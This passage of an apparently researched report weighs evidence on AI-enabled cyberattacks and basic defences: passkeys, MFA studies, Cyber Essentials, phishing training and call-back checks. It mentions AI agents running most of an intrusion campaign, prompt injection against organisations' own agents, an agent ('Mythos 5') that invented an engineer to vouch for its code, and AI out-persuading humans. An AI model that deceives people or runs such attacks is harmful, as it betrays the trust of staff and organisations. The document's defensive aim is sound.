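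Phishing hardly appears in the AI cases, although it is very common elsewhere. In the UK government's survey for 2025/26, described in ITPro's *Depressingly familiar* (2026), 43% of businesses had experienced a breach or attack in the past year, and 38% of all businesses had experienced phishing. Attackers with AI may have less need to deceive anybody when they can search for exposed systems so easily. But AI-written phishing could be widespread without appearing in anyone's list of AI intrusions, because readers can't tell who or what wrote a well-written email. The second explanation seems at least as likely, so phishing's near-absence from the few cases here is a poor reason to neglect it.

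The British figures show no surge in attacks so far. The survey's overall rate was about the same as the year before, and the share of businesses reporting ransomware fell from 3% to 1%. Pinsent Masons reports that the NCSC investigated 337 incidents, down from 429 the previous year, and classed 80 as nationally significant, down from 204.

The agency's incident numbers could have fallen because of fewer serious attacks, less reporting or a change in how it sorts incidents, and nothing published so far shows which. The fall is therefore weak evidence of better defences. The survey also gives little sign that organisations have become much better prepared, since only a quarter of businesses have a formal plan for responding to an incident.

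The cyber insurer Resilience has likewise reported no losses from AI-specific methods. Insurers have good reason to investigate how losses happen because they pay for them, but they learn mainly about their own customers, and an organisation that spies have quietly robbed may never file a claim. The finding also depends on what counts as AI-specific. The firewall attacker relied on AI at every stage but got in by guessing passwords. If they had then encrypted the files of a Resilience customer, the insurer could reasonably have recorded an ordinary ransomware loss.

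### What victims cannot see

In all three directed campaigns, the evidence of AI use came from the attackers' side, so the reports did not depend on victims recognising it. Anthropic could examine how the GTG-1002 group had used Claude. The firewall attacker had left AI-generated plans and source code on a publicly accessible server, and Gambit recovered the materials from the Mexican campaign.

Most victims probably could not have told whether AI was involved, since an AI agent's login looks like any other. The firewall attacker mainly used open-source tools that legitimate security testers also use, so AWS warns that finding one on a system does not prove an intrusion. It advises defenders to watch for odd behaviour, such as a VPN login from an unexpected place or an unexplained attempt to copy the account directory. These signs can reveal an intruder, but not whether they used AI.

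An incident database therefore records AI involvement only when somebody happens to learn of it. The NCSC has better sources than an ordinary company, but it cannot detect AI use that left no trace. Its figures also depend on victims noticing an attack and reporting it. Investigators can often establish how an attacker got in, so the figures support the claim that familiar routes still dominate, but they are much weaker evidence about how many attackers used AI.

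The known cases also probably overrepresent careless attackers and customers of large AI companies. AWS rated the firewall attacker's own security as inadequate, and a more careful criminal would not have left their plans in public. Anthropic can see only the use of its own models, so it would miss attackers who ran an open model on their own computers. Investigators are most likely to miss the more skilled attackers, who might do something new.

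Reports may also overstate AI's role. Security companies gain attention by finding AI in an attack, and attackers now use AI for so many routine jobs that almost any intrusion could be described as AI-driven. Defenders need to know whether AI changed the outcome. AWS's account is convincing on this point because it describes what the attacker could not do without AI. Finding an AI-written script on a compromised machine would be much weaker evidence.

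### New attacks, or the old ones faster?

The NCSC says AI has made existing attacks easier without changing their nature. techUK reports that the agency observed AI being used in real attacks, but never to enable a new class of attack. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that attackers' goals will stay much the same while their speed, scale and efficiency increase. At the launch of the review, NCSC chief Richard Horne said there could be an unprecedented rise in incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*). He blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now exploit at scale.

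Anthropic describes the GTG-1002 campaign as a fundamental shift in how advanced attackers use AI. It estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

The NCSC and Anthropic are mostly describing different things. The NCSC classifies attacks by method, and by that measure GTG-1002 was ordinary, since Anthropic itself says the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools. Anthropic focuses on whether people or AI do the work. Defenders deciding which routes to block should follow the NCSC, because the routes are the same. But the human labour an attack requires has always limited how many organisations an attacker can pursue, and that limit is weakening.

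This matters most to organisations that relied on attackers not thinking them worth the effort. The firewall attacker tried whatever their scans found, regardless of industry. ITPro reports a claim by the security company CrowdStrike that a China-linked group called Vapor Panda used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days, but doesn't say how many succeeded or how the attackers got in. The NCSC expects organisations with old technology and few resources to fall behind those that can afford AI-assisted defence, and so to become more attractive targets.

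Speed can also turn a tolerable weakness into a serious one. An industrial server protected by a single password carries less risk if an intruder needs weeks to find it and understand what it does, because staff have time to notice the intrusion. At the Monterrey utility this took hours, so although the weakness and the method were both old, staff had far less time to notice.

Two developments are more than old attacks done faster. First, an AI agent can attack outsiders nobody meant to target, as happened to myNetwork. Second, attackers can use prompt injection against an organisation's own AI agents, which was not possible before those agents existed. The NCSC's finding concerns attackers' use of AI, so it does not rule out a new kind of attack on AI systems.

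Most successful attacks in the NCSC's latest review still used known flaws, weak credentials or deception, but the review covers only one year, and the agency's forecasts are less reassuring. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the NCSC expects AI-powered malware to feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. Such malware, including LameHug, already exists, but attackers would still need a way to get it into an organisation's systems.

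## Which basic controls work, and how strong is the evidence?

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies of how organisations or accounts with different security controls later fared. Reducing what outsiders can reach and installing patches promptly were consistently the most effective measures. Multi-factor authentication protected individual accounts extremely well, but the results were weaker in studies of whole firms. Few studies had measured the other basic controls, so the case for those depends mostly on how they work and on individual incidents.

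The studies predate intrusions by AI agents. They show how the controls performed against human attackers and simpler automated tools, so defenders have to judge from how each control works whether the same results should hold now.

### Why a passkey defeats a perfect fake

A password works for anyone who has it. Many organisations therefore also ask for a one-time code, which an app generates or a text message delivers. This defeats an attacker who has only guessed or bought the password, but a fake sign-in page can get round it:

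1. An employee follows a link to an exact copy of the company's sign-in page and types their password.
2. The attacker's server immediately enters the password on the real site, which asks for a code.
3. The fake page asks the employee for the code, and the employee types it.
4. The attacker's server enters the code on the real site before it expires, and the site lets the attacker in.

The real site received the right password and code, but it cannot verify who entered them. Notifications that ask an employee to tap "approve" have a similar weakness, because the employee may approve a sign-in that the attacker has just started.

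A passkey consists of two linked cryptographic keys. The employee's device, or a password manager that copies passkeys between devices, holds the private key. The website holds the public key, which is useless for signing in. Each passkey also belongs to one web address. Signing in then works like this:

1. The real site sends the browser a random number, called a challenge.
2. The browser checks the address of the page and looks for a passkey that belongs to it.
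3. The employee unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device uses the private key to sign the challenge together with the page's address.
4. The site uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that the signed address is its own.

A perfect copy of a sign-in page still has a different address, so the browser finds no passkey for it and the sign-in stops. The attacker can relay a challenge from the real site, but the browser will not use that site's passkey on another site's page. The employee doesn't have to notice anything wrong, and has no code to type or read out over the phone.

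Passkeys are particularly useful against AI-generated phishing because the browser compares site addresses, and a convincing email or page doesn't affect that check. According to techUK, the NCSC promotes passkeys as safer and simpler than passwords.

### What a passkey does not stop

A passkey protects only the sign-in. Afterwards the website gives the browser a session token, a piece of data that keeps the employee signed in. Malware on the employee's computer can copy the token, and an attacker who has it can often use the account without signing in. Organisations can reduce the damage by making tokens expire sooner, asking for the passkey again before important changes, and ending every session when they suspect a theft. Organisations often let tokens last longer, partly because staff find frequent sign-ins annoying.

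Attackers can also get around multi-factor authentication through account recovery. People lose phones, so a service needs some way to let them back in, and an attacker can claim to have lost a phone too. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023) points out that falling back to a password makes an account much easier to take over. The researchers set up accounts on websites, turned on multi-factor authentication and went through the recovery process. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) summarises the study as finding that many procedures were insecure and that the researchers could use recovery to bypass the extra factor. Some sites' procedures also differed significantly from their documentation, so an administrator should test recovery instead of relying on the help page.

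An organisation can undermine passkeys in the same way, by leaving the old password active or letting a helpdesk reset an account after a plausible phone call. Passkeys also don't protect against server flaws or malicious packages. They don't protect the credentials that programs use to authenticate to each other, which the GTG-1002 agent found in configuration files.

### What the measurements of multi-factor authentication show

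The largest study, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), covers business accounts in Microsoft's sign-in system between April and September 2022. Meyer, Burt and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, estimated that attackers compromised 1.0071% of accounts without multi-factor authentication and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a 99.22% reduction in risk.

Microsoft could not inspect every account, so a specialist team reviewed a sample of suspicious sessions. The team confirmed 15,195 compromises among accounts without the extra factor and 1,525 among accounts with it. The researchers then used random samples of all accounts to estimate how many compromises the team had not seen, which raised the totals to about 7.1 million and 59,000.

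Without that adjustment, the confirmed cases would give a reduction of about 90%, since the percentages imply that the two groups were of similar size. The adjustment raises the figure to 99% because the researchers estimated that the team had seen about 1 in 40 compromises of protected accounts but only about 1 in 470 compromises of other accounts. Even 90% would be a large benefit, but the method is not precise enough to justify the second decimal place in 99.22%.

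Organisations that turn on multi-factor authentication may also be more careful in other ways, which would make it look more effective than it is. A second test by Meyer and colleagues largely avoids this problem because the attackers already had the password, so an organisation's other precautions would not have helped much. Among 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, they found 7,861 that had multi-factor authentication and that attackers had tried to enter with the correct password. The extra factor stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Text-message codes failed in 1.66% of cases and app-based methods in just under 1%.

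The study did not test passkeys. Their design should protect better against fake pages, but these figures don't show by how much. Meyer and colleagues also cite a 2019 Google study in which sign-in challenges stopped every automated attack and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks. If AI makes targeted attacks cheap, ordinary firms that rely on typed codes could see results closer to 76% than 99%, which is a good reason to move to passkeys.

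The results for whole firms are much less impressive. The insurance broker Marsh compared clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims. Woods and Seymour report that Marsh scored eleven controls by how strongly they correlated with fewer claims. Multi-factor authentication scored lowest, at 1.44, while system hardening, which means removing or locking down features an attacker could use, scored 5.58.

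Both results can be correct. A firm may say it has multi-factor authentication while leaving it off for a contractor or an old remote-access system, and an attacker needs only one unprotected account. Attackers can also bypass sign-in by exploiting a software flaw. Marsh's clients may have been larger firms that faced more determined attackers. Marsh also tested each control separately, so it could not distinguish a control's effect from the effects of other things the same firms did. Its finding is a good reason to check that multi-factor authentication covers every account, but it is weak evidence that sign-in security matters little.

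### Fewer systems facing the internet

Shutting down unneeded systems or taking them offline means attackers can't reach them from the internet to guess passwords or exploit flaws. It also leaves fewer systems to patch and monitor. This matters more now that AI agents can search for exposed systems with little effort, since even a small firm's forgotten test website may attract an attacker.

This control has the most support in Woods and Seymour's review. Besides the Marsh result, a multi-year study of Fortune 500 companies found that networks with more open ports (points where a computer accepts connections) showed more signs of compromise. The insurer Coalition found that policyholders with exposed Fortinet devices were three times as likely to make a claim. Fortinet makes the FortiGate firewalls that the Russian-speaking attacker broke into in early 2026, years after Coalition published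 its result.

Size complicates all of these findings. A large organisation has more systems on the internet and also attracts more attacks, so exposure and incidents would rise together even if closing a port did nothing. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Closing an unneeded system almost certainly helps, because it removes a way in, but a firm should not expect hardening to cut its risk by a factor of 5.58.

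The control usually fails because nobody has a complete list of the systems that can be reached from outside the network. For example, a contractor may open remote access for a weekend job and forget to close it, or a department may set up a cloud service without telling anyone. Checking from outside the network finds systems that an internal inventory has missed.

### Limiting an intruder who gets in

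Least privilege, network separation and lists of approved software are designed on the assumption that some attacks will get past the initial defences. They remove the intruder's easy next steps.

With least privilege, a stolen account can do only what its owner's job requires. An AI agent can search quickly for forgotten permissions and saved passwords, so it is likely to find mistakes a human intruder might miss. But speed is of little use to the agent if the account has no access to the payroll system and the agent finds no way to get any. Tight control of powerful accounts had the second-highest score in Marsh's data, 2.92, though this finding has the same weaknesses as the rest of the study.

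Permissions tend to accumulate as people change jobs, and administrators often share accounts for convenience. Least privilege depends on patching, because software flaws can remove the limits on an account. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) describes a Linux flaw, called Copy Fail, that let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. Attackers could use it only after obtaining a minor account on an unpatched machine, not directly from outside.

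Network separation restricts which computers can connect to each other. If the reception desk's computer cannot reach the server that controls a factory, an intruder who controls that computer has to find another machine that can. This reduces an AI agent's advantage somewhat, because the agent can't explore systems it can't contact. Separation fails when administrators add exceptions that nobody removes, or when the same administrator password works on both sides.

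A computer with a list of approved software runs only the programs on that list. This blocks new malware that a scanner would not recognise, including variants written by AI. But an intruder can often use programs that are already there, such as administration tools and script interpreters. Koch cites a CrowdStrike finding that 81% of intrusions in which a person was operating inside the network involved no malware. Approved lists are also hard to maintain for software developers, who run new code all day.

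Woods and Seymour report no measured effect for network separation or approved-software lists. They warn against reading much into such gaps, because researchers tend to study what they can detect by scanning a company from outside. Those scans miss these two controls, which operate inside the network. The best evidence for them is still investigators' judgements about particular intrusions.

### Backups and logs

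Backups let an organisation restore encrypted or deleted files, but they don't stop an attacker from threatening to publish stolen data. They often fail because the intruder can delete them using the same administrator account that runs everything else, or because nobody has tested restoring from them.

The evidence for testing backups is stronger than the evidence for simply having them. A study by the incident-response company Arete and the research firm Cyentia, which Woods and Seymour include, found no difference in how often organisations with and without backups paid ransoms. Organisations that were able to recover paid in 65% of incidents, compared with 84% for those that were not, and they paid a smaller share of the original demand. The result about recovery is close to true by definition, but together the results suggest that many organisations had backups that did not work when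 needed.

In the same study, organisations with multi-factor authentication also paid the ransom less often (69%, against 81% of those without it). This comparison can mislead, because a second sign-in factor does nothing to restore encrypted files. Woods and Seymour think the difference probably arises because better-run organisations have both multi-factor authentication and a way to restore their files.

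Logs record who signed in, which programs ran and where data went. They help stop an intrusion only if someone, or an automatic alert, reacts in time. An AI agent can try many things quickly, which gives defenders more to notice, but it may also finish overnight, before anyone reads the logs. Logs also fail when staff ignore alerts after too many false alarms, or when the logs sit on a machine where the intruder can erase them. Marsh ranked two kinds of monitoring third and fourth of its eleven controls, with monitoring of individual computers at 2.23. It did not establish that any particular product was better, so a firm with little money should make sure someone receives the alerts it already has before buying more monitoring tools.

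### Does Cyber Essentials reduce incidents?

Cyber Essentials certifies several of these controls together, which lets researchers compare organisations that have the whole set with those that don't. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, cites an NCSC figure from 2022 claims data that certified organisations made 80% fewer insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy.

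Officials now usually cite a higher figure than 80%. The NCSC says that companies with the controls are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim, and The Record quotes the UK's cyber security minister using this figure in October 2024. In February 2026, the UK government said the 92% figure was from "last year" and proved that the scheme works. Either separate years produced identical results or officials have reused an old number. Nobody appears to have published the method, the number of claims or the types of firm involved, so the 80% figure is safer to quote.

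Neither figure proves that the controls caused the difference. According to The Record, fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024 (just over 31,000 of more than 5 million). The few that get certified probably take security more seriously to begin with. Most certified organisations told DSIT's researchers that they would probably have adopted the controls anyway. The researchers could not match the 606 current and former users in their evaluation with similar firms among the 516 that had never been certified, so the evaluation's surveys don't separate the effect of the controls from existing differences between the firms.

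Some evidence points the other way. For 35% of users, the main reason for first becoming certified was that government contracts required it, so not all of them were volunteers with a special interest in security. Incidents can also make controls look less effective than they are. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), based on repeated interviews with the same medium and large organisations, found that those harmed by an incident were more likely to improve on all five Cyber Essentials controls afterwards. A one-off survey would count them as recent victims with good controls. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's review of research on cyber risk, also shows that simple correlations in this field can be spurious.

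If the controls had no effect, other differences between certified and uncertified firms would have to make the uncertified ones five times as likely to claim to explain the 80% gap. Carefulness alone seems unlikely to have that large an effect, particularly since many firms certified because a customer required it. The controls probably account for a substantial part of the gap, but their true effect is probably well below 80%. Comparing the same firms' claims before and after a contract forced them to certify would give a better estimate.

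DSIT also relies on two technical assessments by Such and colleagues. In 2015, they examined 200 flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet and judged that the controls dealt with 99% of them. In 2019, they found 137 flaws that affected at least one of the small-business networks they considered. The controls fully dealt with 69% of these flaws and partly dealt with another 29%.

These are assessments of what the controls should do if everyone applies them properly. Woods and Seymour object that the second assumes firms install patches on time and picks flaws at random, whereas real attackers choose the useful ones. They also cite a survey of Israeli firms that found a more modest effect in practice. Among firms with six easy controls, including two-factor authentication and up-to-date software, 42% reported an attack in the past year, compared with 80% of firms without them. The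 survey relies on firms' own accounts and could not rule out selection either.

Many of these studies come from companies with something to sell, and Woods and Seymour are both affiliated with Coalition, whose data they use. Their main recommendations, closing exposed systems and patching, don't require buying a product, which is somewhat reassuring.

### One stolen password, before and after

An invented accountancy firm with twelve staff shows how the controls work together. A bookkeeper uses the same password at work and on a shopping website. Criminals steal it from the website and give it to an AI agent, which tries it at the firm.

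Before the firm improves its security, the agent needs only the password to log in to the bookkeeper's email. It searches the messages and finds the address of a remote-access page that accepts the same password. The bookkeeper's account has administrator rights, so the agent can install tools and extract the IT contractor's saved password, which gives it access to the file server and the backup drive attached to it. The agent copies every client's tax records, deletes the backups and encrypts the server. The logs record all of this, but nobody reads them, and the firm finds out when staff can't open their files.

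The firm then requires passkeys for email and turns off password sign-in. It takes the remote-access page off the internet, gives staff ordinary accounts and keeps a backup that no office account can change. Its contractor agrees to respond to sign-in alerts. Now the stolen password doesn't open the email account and the agent has no remote-access page to try it on, so the intrusion ends.

Suppose the criminals instead steal a session token from the bookkeeper's home computer. The passkey doesn't stop them from reading the mailbox and sending false invoices to clients. But the token does not open the file server, so they reach one mailbox rather than the whole firm, and an alert about activity from an unfamiliar place prompts the contractor to end the session. If they had also encrypted the server, the firm could restore its files, but the criminals would still have any copies they had stolen.

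The second version assumes that every control works. If the firm had left one old account that was protected only by a password and had access to the server, much of the first version could still happen.

### What to do first, by size of organisation

The Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* on 6 July 2026 in separate versions for small, medium-sized and large organisations. All three cover websites and other internet-facing services, but the amount of work they recommend differs greatly.

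| Task | Small businesses | Medium-sized businesses | Government, critical infrastructure and large enterprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce exposure | Turn off unneeded websites and features | Regularly list internet-facing services; remove unneeded or unsupported ones | List them daily; monitor unsupported ones closely until they are gone |
| Update | Turn on automatic updates for staff devices; ask who patches the websites | Patch internet-facing services rapidly, automatically where a faulty patch is unlikely | Do so for flaws of every severity; have the board accept brief outages |
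| Limit an intruder | Ask whether the website's software has unneeded functions disabled | Give services minimal access; block unnecessary connections | Do the same, and verify that the limits work |
| Notice an attack | Ask how quickly the website's provider would notice | Review logs promptly | Collect logs centrally; prepare narrow, reversible automatic responses |
| Recover | Ask whether the provider can restore a recent, secure backup | Practise restoring from tested, protected backups | Do the same, as part of wider plans for keeping the organisation running |

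The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance for small businesses consists largely of questions for suppliers, which is sensible because such small firms rarely run their own servers. The owner may struggle to judge the answers, so it helps to ask the provider for a demonstration, such as restoring a deleted page. For medium-sized businesses, the Centre divides its advice into immediate and later steps, starting with patching and removing exposed services. For large organisations, it adds a named executive responsible for AI risks, asks boards to fund the work, and suggests supervised use of AI to search the organisation's own code for flaws.

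None of the three versions mentions multi-factor authentication. The omission probably comes from their focus on servers and websites, but a small firm that followed the list exactly could still have its email taken over with one stolen password. Koch, an independent researcher who reviewed public evidence on AI-driven attacks, includes sign-in security among the tasks for the first 30 days. He recommends phishing-resistant sign-in for administrators and remote access, and a review of how the helpdesk resets accounts.

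A firm with little money should start by securing its email and administrator accounts, since email can often be used to reset the passwords for everything else. Major email services include passkeys at no extra charge, so the firm mainly needs an afternoon to set them up and turn off weaker sign-in methods. It should next shut down websites and remote access it doesn't need, and turn on automatic updates. Then it should keep one backup copy where its everyday accounts can't reach it, and restore a few files from that copy as a test. Giving staff ordinary accounts instead of administrator rights is also free, though some staff will complain. Detailed network separation and approved-software lists can wait, because they take more skill to maintain and there is less measured evidence that they work.

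Certification can come after that. DSIT estimates from surveys that certification, including putting the controls in place, costs an average of £1,894 for a firm with fewer than ten staff and £31,459 for a large one. A small firm that can't afford this can still apply the controls without paying for the certificate. According to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, the NCSC wants organisations to treat Cyber Essentials as a starting point and add to it according to their size and risk.

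## How can staff be protected from AI-driven social engineering?

Passkeys and patches protect an organisation even when nobody recognises an attack, but an attacker may be able to bypass technical controls by deceiving staff into paying an invoice, resetting a colleague's password or installing software. AI makes convincing deception much easier, and the largest trials of anti-phishing training have found little or no benefit. Organisations should therefore rely mainly on procedures that stop a harmful request even when the employee who receives it believes it is genuine.

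### What AI changes in a deception

Skilled fraudsters could always study a person, write to them in their own language and spend weeks winning their trust, but each target took hours of work, so they could pursue only a few at a time. An AI model can do the research in under a minute, write fluently in many languages and keep many conversations going at once. It can also play several people who support one another, as the Mythos 5 agent did when an engineer it had invented endorsed the agent's code.

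Fluent writing removes some of the clues that staff have learned to look for. In SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Is Turning Everyday Trust into the Next Malware Battleground*, Ryan Hicks of the consultancy Kroll argues that odd sender addresses, urgent wording and bad grammar are becoming less useful as warning signs. He also describes a trick that involves no message. An attacker publishes what looks like an AI tool's answer to a common computer problem and advertises it in search results. A victim searching for help follows the answer and runs a command that installs malware.

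A cloned voice or face works differently from a well-written email because people treat recognising a colleague as proof of identity, usually without thinking of it as a security check. A good clone passes that check. The experiments below all used text, so they don't show how often cloned voices or fake videos fool employees.

### How well AI-written phishing works

Early language models wrote better phishing emails than ordinary criminals but worse ones than experts. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared emails written by GPT-4 with emails that people wrote using a method called the V-Triad. In an experiment with 112 participants, up to 44% of recipients clicked on the GPT-4 emails and up to 79% on the human-written ones.

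AI-written phishing emails had caught up with expert-written ones in another small experiment, first published as a preprint in December 2024. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 people into four groups. Ordinary scam emails got 12% of recipients to click. Personalised emails got 54% when human experts wrote them, 54% when an AI tool did all the work, and 56% when a person helped the tool. The tool's profiles of its targets were accurate in 88% of cases. With roughly 25 people in each group, one extra click changed a result by about four points, so the experiment can't rank the three kinds of personalised email, but it does show that all three worked far better than ordinary scams.

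A much larger field experiment produced lower figures. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent test emails to the 7,741 staff of a German university as part of its regular security training. They found public information online about roughly half of the staff. AI models turned this into a short profile of each person, chose a plausible sender and wrote a tailored email, for less than three cents per email.

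Staff clicked on 10.0% of the emails that AI had tailored, compared with 3.7% of generic emails written by AI and 4.1% of generic emails written by people, so fluent AI writing did not increase clicks by itself. Czybik and colleagues say tailoring almost tripled the click rate. That is probably an overestimate, because everyone who received a tailored email had some public information online, while most recipients of generic emails had none. Among the 600 people who had public information but received a generic email, click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%.

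Human experts still did better than AI in this experiment. A senior researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 tailored emails, and 24.2% of recipients clicked. But the AI emails came from fairly small models that the researchers ran on their own hardware, and the university had warned its staff to expect a test. Czybik and colleagues therefore consider 10% a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

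Two common defences looked weak. The university's commercial mail filter flagged only 1 of the 3,949 emails, since they read like normal correspondence. Hiding information about staff may not help much, because people with the most public information clicked on tailored emails about half as often as the others. The model tended to lose specific details when it had a lot of material. A better model might not have this problem, so removing details that nobody needs is still sensible.

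### From debate and fundraising to fraud

Phishing experiments usually test a single message, but AI can also hold a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people on how persuasive AI is in conversation. The researchers, mostly from AISI and the University of Oxford, first released the work in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey.

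In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. AI shifted their views 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them only narrowed the gap. The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 50 words and made it wait about 90 seconds before each one, to match the debaters. AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them.

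In the last experiment, participants chatted with an AI model or a professional fundraiser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, then chose how much of a real £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Some of these findings apply directly to fraud. The participants were talking by text to strangers, and whether they felt their partner had lied had almost no relation to how much of the conversation was inaccurate. The effect on donations had vanished about four and a half months later, but a fraudster needs only one decision from a victim. An AI limited to human writing speed is still as persuasive as a coached expert, and a criminal can run many copies of it.

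Other parts of the study don't apply to fraud. The participants had agreed to a paid conversation, they were giving away a small bonus, and the charity was real. More importantly, many frauds depend on false identity and hardly need an argument. A finance clerk already accepts that the company should pay its suppliers, so the fraudster only has to pass for one. Because Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well AI argues, their results are most relevant to slow deceptions, such as befriending a developer or wearing down a helpdesk worker who has said no, and are much weaker evidence about fake invoices.

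Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text in political messages. A cloned voice could still be very dangerous, because an attacker uses it as false proof of identity. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-written does not make it less persuasive, so even staff who learn to recognise AI writing may be little better protected.

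### What training achieves

Most large organisations teach staff to spot phishing by sending them harmless test emails and showing a page of advice to anyone who clicks on the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) evaluated this in a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US healthcare provider. Each employee received one test email a month for eight months. Four groups saw different kinds of training if they clicked, and a fifth saw only an error page.

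On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. The content of the email mattered far more. A message about the recipient's Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change to the holiday policy drew clicks from 30.8%, and training made almost no difference to the rate for the holiday message. The share of employees who had clicked on at least one test email rose from just under 10% after the first month to 56% by the end of the eighth, as people who had avoided several emails fell for later ones.

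The effect was small partly because staff ignored the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later tests than those who had not, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues also found no relationship between failing a test and how recently an employee had taken the compulsory annual security course.

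Other trials are no more encouraging. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, with 14,000 employees, in which trained staff did worse than untrained staff. In a later, smaller study by Lain's team, training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning staff of the consequences of failing again. Laboratory studies with volunteers have had more positive results, probably because volunteers read the material.

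Hicks draws the opposite conclusion and calls for far more training, including practice in recognising deepfakes. He cites no trials, and Kroll sells security advice. The trials described above used emails from before AI-written phishing was common, so they cannot rule out that new kinds of training would work better. But if AI makes the average phishing email more like the holiday message than the password message, existing training will matter even less.

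Training may be more useful for teaching staff what to do than what to notice. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 test campaigns that a large university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Staff clicked on 12.5% of the emails and reported 5.6%. Those who clicked on one email were about twice as likely to click on the next, mostly because some people are more prone to clicking than others. Clicking on one email also seemed to make staff slightly more likely to click again, but this effect largely disappeared when the advice page urged them to report suspicious messages. This was not a randomised trial, so the result is less certain than those from San Diego.

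All these studies measure clicks, which often do no harm. In Hydari and colleagues' study, about 3% of recipients entered a password when the test email was designed to collect one. That is much lower than the click rate, but still worrying when an attacker can keep trying.

### One success in a hundred attempts

Suppose each attempt to deceive an organisation has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For a success rate *p* and *n* attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

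| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.9% (after training as effective as in San Diego) | 9% | 60% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 78% |
| 0.1% (after a second check that stops nine in ten) | 1% | 10% | 26% |

The second row applies the relative reduction of about 9.5% that Ho and colleagues measured. This lowers the attacker's chance of success over 100 attempts from 63% to 60%, and the attacker can cancel that benefit by making about ten more attempts. Ten more tailored emails would cost about 30 cents, based on the figures Czybik and colleagues measured. An independent second check helps far more because it can stop requests that have already fooled somebody.

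The 63% figure is an illustration, not a forecast, because real attempts are not independent. In the San Diego trial, staff clicked on about 12.7% of the emails overall. If everyone had had that same independent chance each month, about 66% would have clicked at least once in eight months. Only 56% did, probably because clicks were concentrated among some of the staff. An organisation can also block a campaign once somebody reports it. But an AI agent can change its approach after each failure, which could make later attempts more likely to work.

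Alert staff are less likely to fall for any one attempt, but an attacker who can easily make many attempts can make up for that. A procedure is more dependable because it applies to every request of a certain kind, including those that seem genuine. If the finance team confirms every change of bank details, the success of a fake email depends much more on whether staff skip the procedure than on how convincing the email is.

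### Procedures that work on a perfect fake

The most useful procedure is to confirm a request through a separate channel that the employee already knows. For a phone call from the "finance director" asking for an urgent payment, it works like this:

1. The employee ends the call without agreeing to anything.
2. They look up the director's number in the company directory, ignoring any number the caller gave.
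3. They ring that number and read out the amount and the account.
4. If nobody answers, the payment waits.

Calling the director back on the number in the directory defeats even a perfect voice clone, because the employee relies on the number they dialled rather than the voice they heard. The attacker would also have to control the director's phone. The check fails if the employee replies to the original message instead, or if the attacker has already persuaded someone to change the number in the directory, so a change to contact details needs the same check as a payment.

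Help Net Security's *Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating* describes attackers who impersonated a well-known Linux Foundation figure on Slack. They sent developers to a fake Google sign-in page, then asked them to install a "certificate" that would let the attackers read encrypted traffic. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation advises developers not to trust a name or profile, and to confirm unusual requests "through a separate, known communication channel".

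Payments and changes to access should also need approval from two people. The software should enforce this by blocking them until a second person approves from their own account. The second person has to check the request against something the attacker did not supply, such as the original contract. The second approval adds very little if that person only asks the first whether the request is fine, or if both attended the same fake video meeting.

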